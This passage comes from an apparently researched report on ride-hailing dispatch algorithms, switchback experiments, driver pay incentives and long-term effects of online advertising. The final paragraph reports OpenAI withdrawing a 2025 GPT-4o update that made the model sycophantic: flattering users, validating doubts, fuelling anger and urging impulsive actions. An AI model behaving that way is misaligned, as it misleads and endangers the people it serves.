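$$\gamma^{\text{ETA}}\, r + \gamma^{\text{ETD}}\, V(s'),$$

where ETA is the time to pickup and ETD the time to the destination. Uber thus credits the whole fare at pickup, while DiDi spreads it over the ride. As the two-zone example showed, crediting a fare early favours long trips if the discount is steep.

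A network trained only on completed trips would learn about a suburb only from drivers who found a passenger there. Uber therefore adds drivers' idle time to the training data as transitions with zero reward. For a wait of length $d$, the network learns to predict $\gamma^d V(s')$, which lowers the value of places where drivers often wait a long time and of trips that end there.

Uber calls these events negative signals, but their reward is zero, and the loss comes from the discount. Uber's model has no final day, so waiting does not use up a limited supply of working time, and with γ equal to 1 it would not reduce the value at all. If the value halved every two hours (an invented figure), a 50-minute wait would remove about a quarter of it. The discount factor, which Uber's engineers describe as a numerical trick, therefore also determines how much idle time reduces the value. In DiDi's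 model, waiting reduces the value even without a discount because the day ends.

Uber checks the network's predictions against the average earnings of drivers who started from the same area at the same time. If the two agree less closely than before, the matching system automatically uses the predictions less often.

### How a switchback test can credit the wrong algorithm

All three companies used switchback tests, so one dispatcher's effects could carry over into the other's time slices. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) reports that standard *t*-tests often fail to capture this carry-over and find no significant difference.

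We can estimate the size of the problem with a simple model. Suppose a new dispatcher changes hourly earnings by an amount $D$ once the cars have settled into a new pattern, and the distance from that pattern shrinks exponentially with time constant $\theta$. If the two dispatchers alternate in slices of length $T$, the test measures only this share of $D$:

$$1 - \frac{2\theta}{T}\tanh\left(\frac{T}{2\theta}\right).$$

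The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. With $\theta$ equal to one hour, the cars are 95% of the way to the new pattern after three hours, roughly matching the two to three hours that Lyft's measures took to settle. A test with one-hour slices would then measure 8% of the delayed effect. Three-hour slices would measure 40%, four-hour slices 52% and day-long slices 92%. The test misses part of the effect because each dispatcher starts its slices with cars still in the pattern left by the other.

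A test can pick the wrong policy if it counts immediate effects in full but delayed effects only in part. Suppose ranking by fare immediately raises drivers' earnings by 1% but lowers them by 2% once cars have settled in the wrong places. Used permanently, it would reduce their earnings by 1%. A test with three-hour slices would count the whole immediate gain but only 0.8 points of the delayed loss, and report an improvement of 0.2%.

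Lyft discards the data just before and after each switch. In the model, discarding the first two hours of every four-hour slice raises the measured share of the delayed effect from 52% to 89%, but loses half the data. Engineers also need to know how long carry-over lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) derives the best design for a given carry-over duration and provides a procedure for estimating that duration from data.

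*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) measured carry-over, the effect a dispatch policy still has after another replaces it, by running copies of a ride-sharing simulator with identical drivers and requests but different policies. Most of the carry-over disappeared within a time slice of about 4,000 seconds (67 minutes), though it never vanished completely. Lyft's real cities took two to three hours to settle, so a slice length chosen in a simulator may be too short.

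Switching less often reduces carry-over, but the longer slices leave fewer comparisons over which to average out other sources of error. Those listed in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) include regular cycles in demand, correlation between results at different times, and other changes made during the test. To balance the demand cycles, DiDi reverses the order of its two algorithms on alternate days, while Lyft runs the test for a second week with the algorithms swapped in every slot.

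### What the tests found

In DiDi's most recent test, *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate steps of prediction, weighting and assignment with one model that reads the whole batch and selects pairs one after another. The model was trained on completed trips and on records of whether drivers accepted and whether either side cancelled.

| System | Compared with | Test | Reported result |
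|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi, neural-network values (Qin and colleagues) | Minimising pickup distance | Three-hour slices, several cities | Driver income, response and fulfilment up 0.5–2% |
| DiDi, continuous learning (*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*) | Existing dispatcher | Three-hour slices, five cities, two weeks | Driver income up 1.3% |
| Lyft (Azagirre and colleagues) | Existing dispatcher | All its cities, about a month in 2021 | Requests without a driver down 13%, rider cancellations down 3%, five-star ratings up 1% |
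| Uber (Uber) | Not described | Series of tests worldwide | Driver earnings up 0.52%, rider cancellations down 2.2% |
| DiDi, one-model dispatcher (Liu and colleagues) | Existing dispatcher | One-hour slices, three cities, two weeks | Driver income up 2.99%, completion up 3.86% |

The response rate is the share of requests that get a driver, and the fulfilment or completion rate is the share that end in a finished trip. All of these are the companies' own figures.

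DiDi's gain of 0.5–2% is relative to an older dispatcher that minimised pickup distance, so it does not measure the harm of maximising fares. It also doesn't isolate the value of looking ahead, because the new weight added the fare and the value of the destination at the same time and changed how much a long pickup counted. To measure the harm, DiDi would have had to run a dispatcher that ranked trips by fare alone, which it had good reasons not to impose on its passengers.

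Rawat reports that the gain from continuous learning was concentrated in the larger cities, while the smallest markets saw no change or a slight decline. A plausible reason is that small markets have fewer trips to learn from. After DiDi made this dispatcher the main one in a large international market, its researchers estimated improvements of up to 5.3% in major measures. The estimate could be that high partly because a permanent change has no carry-over between alternating slices to hide its benefits. But 5.3% is the top of a range, and without those slices it is harder to rule out other changes in the market as the cause.

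Lyft's 13% is a relative reduction, so if 10 in every 100 requests had gone without a driver before, 8.7 would afterwards. Lyft estimates from internal models that the additional rides bring in more than $30 million a year, but it doesn't give a percentage for driver earnings. The tests took place during the recovery from the pandemic, when drivers were often scarce and good matching was especially difficult, so the benefit may be smaller when drivers are plentiful.

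Uber's 0.52% gain in driver earnings is small, though the system runs in over 400 cities. Uber doesn't report a margin of error or how long each test slice lasted, so we can't tell how much of the delayed effect the tests captured. The company lists delayed feedback as an unsolved problem, because the consequences of a match often appear hours later.

GenMatch produced the largest gain in driver income, apparently by selecting matches that were more likely to go ahead. Offers to drivers fell by 0.17%, but completed trips rose by 3.84%. When Liu and colleagues replayed past requests in a simulator, two methods based on long-run values produced 0.02–0.57% less total trip revenue than DiDi's existing dispatcher. These results suggest that a platform can sometimes gain more by avoiding failed matches than by improving its estimates of the future.

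It is weak evidence against looking ahead, however, because GenMatch still uses an estimate of future value as one of its inputs, and one-hour slices would capture little of any delayed effect on where cars end up. The simulator also does not closely match the real market. In the one city where Liu and colleagues used both, GenMatch raised trip revenue by 0.55% in the simulator and by 4.89% in live operation. *RideGym* found that changing the random noise that learning methods use to explore could change which method came out ahead, which is another reason for caution about simulated rankings.

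### Driverless fleets

A platform with driverless cars can move an empty car after a drop-off without persuading a driver to go. This makes a poor destination less costly, as the empty drive back did in the two-zone example, but the car still earns nothing while it drives empty.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Optimization Proxy for Ride-Hailing Vehicle Relocation*, Yuan, Chen and Van Hentenryck studied a fleet, driverless or staffed, that follows instructions exactly. They trained a model to imitate an optimisation program that decides how many cars to move between zones, then improved the model with reinforcement learning that penalised both riders' waiting time and the time cars spend relocating. In simulated weekday rush hours in Manhattan, average relocation time fell from 4.03 minutes with the original program to 3.62 minutes with the improved model, while riders waited 2.21 minutes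 with both.

Uber already uses its value estimates to match and reposition driverless cars, but its post doesn't report results for those cars separately. In *The Robotaxi Placement Problem*, Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues (2026) give theoretical results on where idle cars should wait. They choose positions for $k$ cars before $k$ riders appear at random, to minimise the expected total distance between cars and riders when each car is matched to one rider.

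Drawing the cars' locations at random from the same distribution as demand gives an expected distance to riders at most twice the best possible. Let $C$ be the expected distance from the best placement to the riders. The randomly placed cars have the same distribution as riders, so their expected distance to the best placement is also $C$. The route from the random locations to the riders through the best placement therefore averages $2C$, and the direct route can't be longer. The model covers a single round of pickups, so it does not include where the riders are going or where the cars will be afterwards.

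## How do pay rules change which trips drivers take and whether they stay?

Drivers who can refuse trips have a reason to do so whenever the pay for a trip doesn't account for how it will reduce their later earnings. Researchers have worked out in detail which trips drivers refuse under a surge bonus or a fare that doesn't depend on the destination. They know much less about whether pay rules affect how long drivers stay with a platform.

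Drivers also optimise, and their reward and horizon may differ from the dispatcher's. They can be selective about trips even when the platform hides the destination until pickup. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) note in *Driver Surge Pricing* that some drivers phone the passenger to ask the destination, or cancel at pickup. Selective drivers earn more, but other drivers get the trips they refuse and passengers wait longer.

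### Why a proportional bonus makes short trips unattractive

Platforms raise prices during a surge, when demand is high relative to the number of free drivers. Uber and Lyft used to pass the increase on to drivers by multiplying their normal pay, so the bonus grew with the length of the trip.

Suppose a driver normally earns $0.60 a minute on trips, and a surge that doubles this rate will end in 10 minutes. Any trip that starts before then earns the surge rate for its full length. The driver can take a 10-minute trip now, or refuse it and wait 5 minutes for a 40-minute trip. The short trip pays $12. After a 5-minute wait, the driver can then drive for 30 minutes at the normal rate and earn $18, which makes $30 in 45 minutes. The long trip pays $48 in the same 45 minutes.

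Suppose the platform instead pays the normal rate plus a fixed $12 for every surge trip, which costs it the same as doubling the rate on a 20-minute trip. The driver then earns $36 whether they take the short trip or refuse it and get the long one. Refusing the short trip no longer earns them more, and they might refuse it and never get the long request.

Garg and Nazerzadeh model this choice for a single driver in a market that switches at random between a surge state and an ordinary state. Requests for trips of varying lengths arrive at random, and the driver sees each trip's length and can refuse the trip without penalty. Pay depends on the state when the trip starts, even if the state changes during the ride. The driver maximises average earnings per hour over the long run, which is Howard's gain. A pay rule is *incentive compatible* if accepting every request achieves that maximum.

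If the market never changes, pay proportional to trip length is incentive compatible, meaning that drivers earn the most by accepting every trip. A driver who refuses short trips still earns the same rate per minute of driving but spends more time waiting. When there are surges, proportional pay is no longer guaranteed to be incentive compatible. During a surge, a driver may earn more by refusing short trips, because a short trip can use up the rest of the surge for little money. At ordinary times, the driver may earn more by refusing long trips, because the next surge may begin while the driver is busy.

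The paper's main theorem gives a pay rule that corrects for this. For a trip of length $\tau$ that starts in state $i$, the driver receives

$$w_i(\tau) = m_i\tau + z_i\,q_{i\to j}(\tau),$$

$$q_{i\to j}(\tau) = \frac{\lambda_{i\to j}}{\Lambda}\left(1-e^{-\Lambda\tau}\right).$$

The first term is an ordinary rate per minute. In the second, $\lambda_{i\to j}$ is the rate at which the market switches from state $i$ to state $j$, $\Lambda$ is that rate plus the rate of switching back, and $q_{i\to j}(\tau)$ is the probability that the market is in state $j$ when the trip ends. During a surge, the second term therefore pays the driver for the risk that the surge will be over at drop-off.

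If surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them average an hour, that probability is 45% for a 10-minute trip, 65% for a 20-minute trip and 77% for a 40-minute trip. It never exceeds 80%. Because the extra pay rises quickly and then levels off as trips get longer, a fixed bonus is a good approximation for all but the shortest trips.

The constants $m_i$ and $z_i$ can always be set so that the driver's best policy is to accept every surge trip. The theorem extends this guarantee to ordinary trips only if ordinary earnings are above a certain fraction of surge earnings. If they are far below that level, no pay rule for ordinary periods can make accepting every trip the best policy, because the driver would rather stay free for the next surge.

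When the platform adds a fixed bonus to a per-minute rate, a driver's best policy in a surge may be to take short and long trips but refuse medium ones. The bonus is enough to justify a very short trip, but a medium trip uses up more of the surge for the same bonus. Garg and Nazerzadeh calculated that a fixed bonus would still lead drivers to accept every surge trip in more of the conditions they consider typical than a proportional bonus would. In those conditions, surges are short and leave time for only one or two trips. For a surge that lasts most of the day, they suggest that a proportional bonus may be better.

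### Evidence from RideAustin and Lyft

Garg and Nazerzadeh tested whether short surge trips were worth less to drivers by analysing about 503,000 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing company in Texas, from February to April 2017. They matched the driver on each trip with another who appeared to be free nearby, and compared what the two earned over the next 90 minutes. RideAustin paid a proportional bonus. As the surge multiplier rose, long trips became more valuable to drivers but short ones did not, and drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip.

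They then recalculated the drivers' pay with a fixed bonus, keeping total spending at each surge level the same. During high surges, this raised the value of short trips by about $15 an hour. The calculation assumes that drivers would have taken the same trips under either rule, so it measures the change in incentives but not how drivers would respond to it. Nazerzadeh also worked at Uber, whose switch to a mostly fixed surge bonus drew on this theory.

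Lyft replaced its proportional bonus with a fixed amount tied to an area on the driver's map, which the driver earns by entering the area and completing the next ride. Ong, Freund and Crapis (2021) report in *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* that, in live operation, the new system increased bookings by 0.5% and reduced driver cancellations by 13%. The theory predicts the fall in cancellations, but the fixed amount may not be the only cause. Lyft also began showing drivers where to go and guaranteeing the bonus, whereas a multiplier could disappear before they arrived.

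Bonuses for being in a particular place are hard to set. An early version of Lyft's system based them on the estimated value of one more driver in each place. But that value falls sharply once a place has as many drivers as requests, and Lyft was moving many drivers at once. The system sometimes spent up to 15 times its budget, and Lyft had to withdraw the product from a major city. DiDi's dispatcher has a similar weakness because it also estimates each driver's value separately.

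### Fares that account for the destination

The surge model leaves out location, so it cannot explain why a driver would refuse a trip to a quiet suburb. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) proposes fares that depend on origin, destination and time, so that drivers gain nothing by refusing a trip.

Let $V(a,t)$ be the continuation value, after costs, of being in place $a$ at time $t$. If a trip to place $b$ costs the driver $c$ and ends at time $t'$, a fare $p$ makes it exactly as good as the driver's best alternative when

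$$p = c + V(a,t) - V(b,t').$$

The fare therefore includes the continuation value the driver gives up. In the two-zone example, the suburban trip paid $30, but the driver would have needed $42.60 to be indifferent between taking and declining it. Under this kind of pricing, the passenger would pay $42.60 or go without the ride. Ma and colleagues point out that taxis already add surcharges for some suburban trips because the driver may have to return empty.

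In one example, a driver is free near the stadium ten minutes before the end of the Super Bowl. The platform sets prices from current demand alone and sends the driver away on a cheap trip that leads to earnings of at most 5 after costs. If the driver refuses and waits for the game to end, the next trip pays 50, or 25 after costs. In the best plan, all three drivers wait at the stadium or move there, and each makes 50 after costs. The total value to riders minus drivers' costs is then 205, compared with at most 25 if the drivers follow the platform's short-sighted dispatches.

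The driver who refuses the low-fare trip also increases that total, because a passenger with a more valuable trip gets a ride. A high refusal rate may therefore indicate that the dispatcher optimises over a shorter period than its drivers do. Penalising refusals would lead drivers to accept more of the trips they are assigned, but it would not improve the assignments.

The mechanism plans every driver's route to maximise total value, then finds fares at which no driver would prefer a different route. Several sets of fares usually meet this condition, and the mechanism uses the one that pays drivers the least. Each driver then earns exactly what one more identical driver would add to the total value. If a driver deviates from the plan, the mechanism calculates a new one from the drivers' current positions.

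The mechanism does not recalculate its plan while every driver follows it, because recalculating could lower fares it has already offered. In another of the paper's examples, the plan sends a driver to a place where the fare is 5, but recalculating when the driver arrives would cut the fare to 0. The driver could have earned 4 elsewhere, so a driver who expected the recalculation would ignore the instruction. If the original plan stays in place, following instructions is each driver's best choice provided the others do the same. Ma and colleagues prove that no mechanism with the same economic properties can make following instructions the best choice regardless of what other drivers do.

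These guarantees require the platform to know all supply and demand over the planning period, which might be half an hour. The model also assumes that drivers are willing to keep working until the period ends and don't care where they finish. *Ridesharing with Driver Location Preferences* (Rheingans-Yoo, Kominers and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the last assumption by letting each driver name a favourite place. Its mechanism pays drivers less for trips that start there, because they already value being there, and uses the threat of a penalty to discourage false answers.

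### Did Austin's drivers lose by going to the suburbs?

In *Evaluation of Ride-Sourcing Search Frictions and Driver Productivity*, Zuniga-Garcia, Tec and colleagues (2018) used about 1.4 million trips from September 2016 to April 2017 to measure what RideAustin's drivers earned after a drop-off. Their continuation payoff is the next trip's fare divided by the time from the first drop-off to the end of that next trip, including the wait and the drive to the passenger. It averaged $23.50 an hour after a drop-off in the centre, $20.60 across the city and $17.40 at the airport. Drivers typically waited 10 to 13 minutes in the centre, but 20 to 30 minutes in outlying towns such as Buda.

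Including the fare and duration of the first trip changed the ranking. When the first trip started in the centre, drivers averaged $29.80 an hour over two trips if it also ended there, compared with $34.00 across all destinations. The most productive first trips went to the suburbs, because longer trips paid enough to make up for the longer wait afterwards.

This is evidence against assuming that a well-paid trip to the suburbs usually leaves a driver worse off. Waits in Austin were also much shorter than the 50 minutes in the two-zone example. In that example, the suburban trip became the better choice once the wait fell below about 24 minutes. So whether ranking trips by fare harms drivers depends on the city and its fares.

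The study probably understates how much drivers lose from a bad destination, though. It excludes waits of more than an hour to avoid counting breaks and work for other companies, but this also excludes drivers who were stranded that long. It leaves out fuel and other costs of driving empty, and it stops after the second trip, so it ignores the effect of where that trip ends. Garg and Nazerzadeh also found that long trips were worth more to RideAustin's drivers during surges, but they used data from the same company and an overlapping period, so the two results are not independent.

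Surge pricing widened the differences between destinations. The continuation payoff varied across the city by about $16 an hour with surge payments and about $10 without them. Drivers dispatched from the same place could therefore earn quite different amounts because of where their passengers happened to be going.

### When drivers know the dispatch rules

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires platforms to explain to workers the main parameters of their automated decisions. A driver could give that explanation to a language model and ask which offers to accept. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulated a Manhattan fleet of 500 drivers, each represented by a language model told to maximise that driver's net income.

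In a simulation, the platform offered idle drivers money to move to other zones. Under a reactive policy, it based these offers on requests it had just lost, and under a forecasting policy, it based them on predicted demand. Drivers declined about 80% of the offers when they did not know the rules and 25% when they did. Disclosing the rules reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% under the reactive policy and did not change it under the forecasting policy.

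Under the forecasting policy, driver income, platform profit and the share of requests served were each about 10–12% higher with self-interested drivers than with drivers who followed every instruction. In simulated fleets where only some drivers used a language model, the reactive policy led those drivers to gain mostly by taking fares from drivers who followed instructions. Under the forecasting policy, they served passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride.

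The effect of a driver's self-interest on others thus depended on whether the platform took future outcomes into account. But the drivers were simulated, with a single goal and no memory of earlier decisions, so a run of bad offers could not discourage them. The results are evidence about which offers a well-informed driver might take, not about which drivers would still be working months later.

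### Does erratic pay make drivers leave?

In airport queues, accepting more trips today might mean fewer drivers later. Uber and Lyft offer each request to the driver who has waited longest, and pass it down the queue if that driver declines. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, short trips pay about $10 to $20 on average and long ones can average $60. The driver at the front of a busy queue can decline a short trip and get another offer within seconds. If each refusal takes 10 seconds, 12 refusals take two minutes, and the passenger may well have cancelled by then, before the request reaches drivers further back who would have taken it.

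The platform could force drivers to accept the trips they are offered. Castro, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms*, argue that this improves reliability in the short run but makes a driver's pay depend on luck. After waiting as long as two hours, a driver might get a trip worth $9 or one worth more than $60. A $9 fare after a two-hour wait comes to less than $4.50 an hour. They say this variation discourages drivers from working for the platform again and eventually leads them to leave.

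That last step is an assumption. Castro and colleagues model how drivers behave in the queue and give no data on how many quit after a bad run. The claim is plausible, particularly for new drivers, who may judge the work by a few trips. For a driver who makes dozens of airport trips a month, much of the luck should average out, and low average pay could matter more than variation between trips.

Their solution, which does not depend on the claim, divides the queue into groups, such as the first ten drivers and the next ten. Each request goes to a random driver in the first group and, if that driver declines, to one in the next group. Someone near the front can no longer count on another offer within seconds, so they have more reason to accept. Requests for short trips also reach the back of the queue sooner, where drivers will accept less to skip the remaining wait. In simulations based on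 Chicago data, this increased revenue, completed trips and driver earnings compared with strict queue order, and drivers' payoffs after waiting costs varied little.

Other work on pay and retention makes the same assumption or measures something other than retention. Ma and colleagues mention that unequal pay might lead drivers to leave, but their model covers a single planning period, so it can't show whether drivers come back on later days. Zuniga-Garcia and colleagues suggest that volatile earnings can limit long-term participation, but they measure only earnings. According to Ong and colleagues, Lyft's internal surveys found that the vast majority of drivers preferred the fixed bonus to the old one, but this preference doesn't show that drivers stayed.

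A platform could test the claim with its existing records. When drivers start from the same place at about the same time, chance largely determines who gets the trip to a poor destination. The platform could compare new drivers who were unlucky in their first weeks with those who were lucky, and count how many of each are still active three months later. RideAustin's public data identify individual drivers over about ten months, which would allow a rough version of this test, although a driver who disappears from the records may have switched to another company.

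## Where else has immediate revenue or approval misled a deployed system?

Outside ride-hailing, the best measurements come from advertising. A website that shows more ads earns more at first, but its users may learn to ignore ads or visit less often. Google and LinkedIn have both run experiments lasting about three months to measure how much of the early gain lasts. They can do this more easily than a ride-hailing platform because their users don't compete for the same cars. There is less evidence on chat assistants. Their developers can see immediately whether a user liked an answer, but they rarely find out whether it helped.

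### How Google separated learned behaviour from the immediate effect

In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people's response to the ads on Google's search pages changes with experience. They call a learned fall in the tendency to click on ads *ads blindness*, and a learned rise *ads sightedness*.

Companies usually evaluate a change to a website with an A/B test, which gives one random group of users the current version, A, and another group the new version, B. Suppose B shows more ads. People in group B click on more ads on the first day because there are more to click on. After some weeks, they may also have become less inclined to click on any ad. The test measures only the combined effect, however long it runs.

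Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang summarise the work in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They explain that the learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate one. The immediate effect also drifts with the seasons and other changes to the search engine, and even a small drift can hide what users have learned. The team found it basically impossible to correct for this drift with a statistical model.

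Google solved the problem by comparing people who see the same page today but saw different pages in the past. The simplest way is to add a "post-period" to the test. After one group has seen version A and the other version B for months, both get the same version, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from what they saw earlier. But Google gets no result until the treatment ends, often several months later.

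A second design gives results while the experiment is still running. Google tells users apart by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. It keeps one set of cookies on version B for the whole experiment. Each day it also picks a new random set from a large pool that otherwise gets version A, and gives that set B for that day only.

| Group | Earlier days | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Long exposure | B | B |
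| One-day exposure | A, almost always | B |
| Control | A | A |

Comparing the one-day group with the control group gives the immediate effect of B. Comparing the long-exposure group with the one-day group gives the learned effect, because both groups see B on the same day and differ only in their past exposure to it.

For example, suppose that showing more ads raises revenue by 4% in the one-day group. That group clicks on 3.00% of the ads it sees, while the long-exposure group clicks on 2.85%, which is 5% less. If nothing else changes, revenue ends up at 1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988 of its original level. The extra ads therefore lose 1.2% in the long run, although they looked profitable on the first day. (These figures are invented.)

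Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's tendency to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along the curve

$$L(t) = L_\infty\left(1 - e^{-t/\theta}\right),$$

where $L(t)$ is the learned effect after time $t$ and $L_\infty$ is its final size. The time constant $\theta$, which sets the speed of learning, was about the same for all ten. If it were 60 days (again an invented figure), 78% of the change would have happened after three months but only 21% after two weeks. The average over those two weeks would include just 11% of the final effect, so a two-week test would count the immediate revenue in full and miss most of what users later learn.

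### Why bad ads reduce clicks on good ones

The quality of the ads that people have already seen or clicked on drives the learned effect. Hohnhold and colleagues measured quality by how relevant an ad was and how good the page it linked to was. People who repeatedly see irrelevant ads, or click through to poor pages, become less willing to click on later ads, including good ones. A bad ad can therefore earn Google money from a click but reduce what it earns from that person's later searches.

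The team used this finding to build models that predict the learned effect from early quality measurements. They had few data points because each one came from a study that usually took about three months. The models worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads system, but the effects of changes to the page's visual design were much harder to predict.

One possible weakness is that the study tracked cookies rather than people, and a cookie that survives three months may belong to an unusual kind of user. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because there is no obvious reason why ad quality would predict such a bias. They also ran comparisons where no effect should appear and checked that effects varied sensibly with the size of the treatment.

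### What Google changed

In 2011 Google altered its ad auction, which decides which ads appear and in what order, to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. An internal presentation that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) published as an exhibit in its antitrust case against Google gives the form of such a score:

$$\text{long-term value} = \text{bid} \times \text{pCTR} - \beta.$$

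The bid is what the advertiser offers for a click, pCTR is the predicted probability of a click, and β is the "blindness" cost. Suppose one advertiser bids $4 for an ad with a 3% chance of a click, and another bids $2 for an ad with a 5% chance. The ads are worth 12 cents and 10 cents in immediate revenue, so an auction based on immediate revenue alone ranks the $4 bid first. If β is 5 cents for the first ad and 1 cent for the second, their long-term values are 7 cents and 9 cents, and the $2 bid ranks first. The β term corrects immediate revenue just as the value of the destination corrects a fare.

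The slides also describe a set of changes called Melting Pot, which sharply reduced the number of ads by raising the minimum score an ad needed to appear. Revenue per thousand searches fell a lot at first and recovered after several weeks. Total revenue took several months to recover, and people eventually searched about 0.4% more. If Google had judged Melting Pot on its first two weeks, it would probably have abandoned the changes.

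Raising the minimum score also makes advertisers pay more, so the recovery might not be entirely due to users. The higher price applies from the first day, so it can't easily explain a recovery that took months, but a slow change in what advertisers were willing to bid could explain it.

Google's best-known use of this research was on phones, where Hohnhold and colleagues found strong learned effects and Google cut the number of ads on its search pages by about 50% over two years. In their summary of the work, they report that this improved both user experience and the business. In the abstract of their 2015 paper, they add that focusing on user satisfaction could help reduce the number of ads across the internet, with a neutral or even positive long-run effect on business.

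Google measured the learned change in clicking directly, by comparing groups of users, but partly inferred the long-run effect on revenue. According to the summary, an experiment on users can't capture how advertisers respond. If a company halves its ads, advertisers might bid more for the remaining places or spend their money elsewhere. The result also doesn't mean that half of all ads are worthless everywhere. Because ad quality drives the learned effect, removing the worst ads could pay for itself where removing ads at random would not.

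### LinkedIn's smaller late effect

LinkedIn, the professional social network, ran a similar experiment on its feed, where ads appear between posts from a member's contacts. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, changed only how closely the ads followed one another and kept their quality constant. They write revenue as a product:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{sessions} \times \frac{\text{ads shown}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{ad shown}} \times \frac{\text{payment}}{\text{click}}.$$

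Placing ads closer together immediately raises the number of ads per session, but members may later learn to ignore ads, visit less often, or become less valuable to advertisers.

The normal minimum gap between ads was 6, and LinkedIn tested settings from 3 to 9 on its mobile app. It fixed each setting for about a million members for roughly three months. Another group of about 50 million had the usual gap but got a different setting about once in every 240 draws. LinkedIn compared the members on each fixed setting with the sessions in which the larger group happened to have the same setting. This is the cookie-cookie-day comparison with member accounts in place of cookies, so members who clear their browser stay in the same group.

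More ads raised revenue, but members clicked on a smaller share of them and were less active in the feed. Members who had been shown ads at a gap of 3 for months clicked less than members who had just been switched to it, and revenue from the first group kept declining relative to the second. With a gap of 9, clicking improved over time. These learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones. More ads still earned more after three months, so a short test would have correctly found a gain but overstated it.

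The response depended on how often people used LinkedIn:

- Daily users reacted strongly at first, with a change in clicking two to three times as large as that of people who hadn't visited in the previous month. Their behaviour then stayed fairly flat.
- The less active groups reacted slowly and showed the largest learned effects. The clicking of people who had been away for a month eventually caught up with that of daily users.

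Total interactions with posts showed no measurable learned effect, because active members produce most of them, but the number of different people who interacted did change over time. A platform that tracks only total activity could therefore miss that its occasional users are gradually disengaging.

LinkedIn measured only part of the later harm. Yan and colleagues reported most of the learned effects while they were still growing and removed the revenue scale from their charts, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the early gain would eventually disappear. The experiment also couldn't show whether advertisers would pay less, because every group drew on the same advertisers. LinkedIn's learned effect may have been smaller than Google's because ad quality stayed constant, or because people use a feed differently from a search engine.

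### When showing fewer ads does not pay

Another experiment gives less support to the idea that websites show too many ads, because immediate revenue and users' response both favoured the higher number. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes a 2017 test on a search engine with nearly 3 million users. For two months, half of them saw fewer of the prominent ads among their search results. The search engine earned less from this group, but the group also used it less, so some of the missing ads had evidently been useful to people.

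The test lasted two months, long enough for much of the learning that Google observed but not necessarily all. The search engine also already used a quality threshold to decide which ads could appear in those positions, so it may have started with fewer bad ads to remove.

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) argues that most digital platforms rely on advertising partly because users are more sensitive to being charged money than to seeing ads. This does not establish how many ads would earn a platform the most in the long run.

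### Bing's broken search results

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor search results. Two of Bing's main business measures improved as a result. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the ads were more attractive compared with the bad results.

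Microsoft's executives were aiming for a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and the bug appeared to help with both. To explain why this was misleading, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

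The bug raised the number of queries per session, which a good search engine should usually reduce, because people who find an answer quickly need fewer queries. The number of users is no help in an experiment, because the company decides how many go into each group. That leaves sessions per user, the number of times people come back, which Bing made a key part of its criterion for judging experiments.

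Queries per session is difficult to use even when the goal is to reduce it. A fall may mean that people found the answer sooner, or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues recommend minimising it only if users still complete their tasks.

They did not measure the later harm. They argue that the bug was like a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere. If revenue per user stayed 30% higher, Bing would have to lose about 23% of its users before its total revenue fell below the starting point, since 1/1.3 is about 0.77. If queries per user stayed 10% higher, it would have to lose about 9% before total queries did the same. Losses of that size are plausible for a search engine with persistently poor results, because users can easily switch to a rival. But they remain a prediction, since testing it would mean leaving the bug in place, which no sensible company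 would do.

Bing later applied the lesson to an ad format with extra links to pages on the advertiser's site. Bing (2013) describes an experiment meant to raise revenue per user without reducing the main measures of user engagement. The links raised revenue but reduced engagement, probably because they took up more space. Bing then offset the extra space by showing fewer ads per query on average. The feature still added tens of millions of dollars a year, with no measurable effect on users.

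### A case where early and late results agreed

An immediate rise in revenue can also be real. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter on online experiments, describes a simple change to Bing's ads that raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. The increase triggered an automatic alert, because jumps of that size usually come from a serious bug, such as charging advertisers twice. But there was no bug, the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse, and the result held up when Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period.

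Bing had put off this change for months, so too much caution about early results would have cost it revenue too. The repeated tests did not follow one group of users for a long time, so they could have missed a slow learned effect like the one at Google. But a large hidden loss is less likely when revenue rises and users' behaviour stays steady. The search bug raised revenue even more, and only information about users could have shown that something was wrong.

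### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Developers of chat assistants face a similar problem when they train on users' approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

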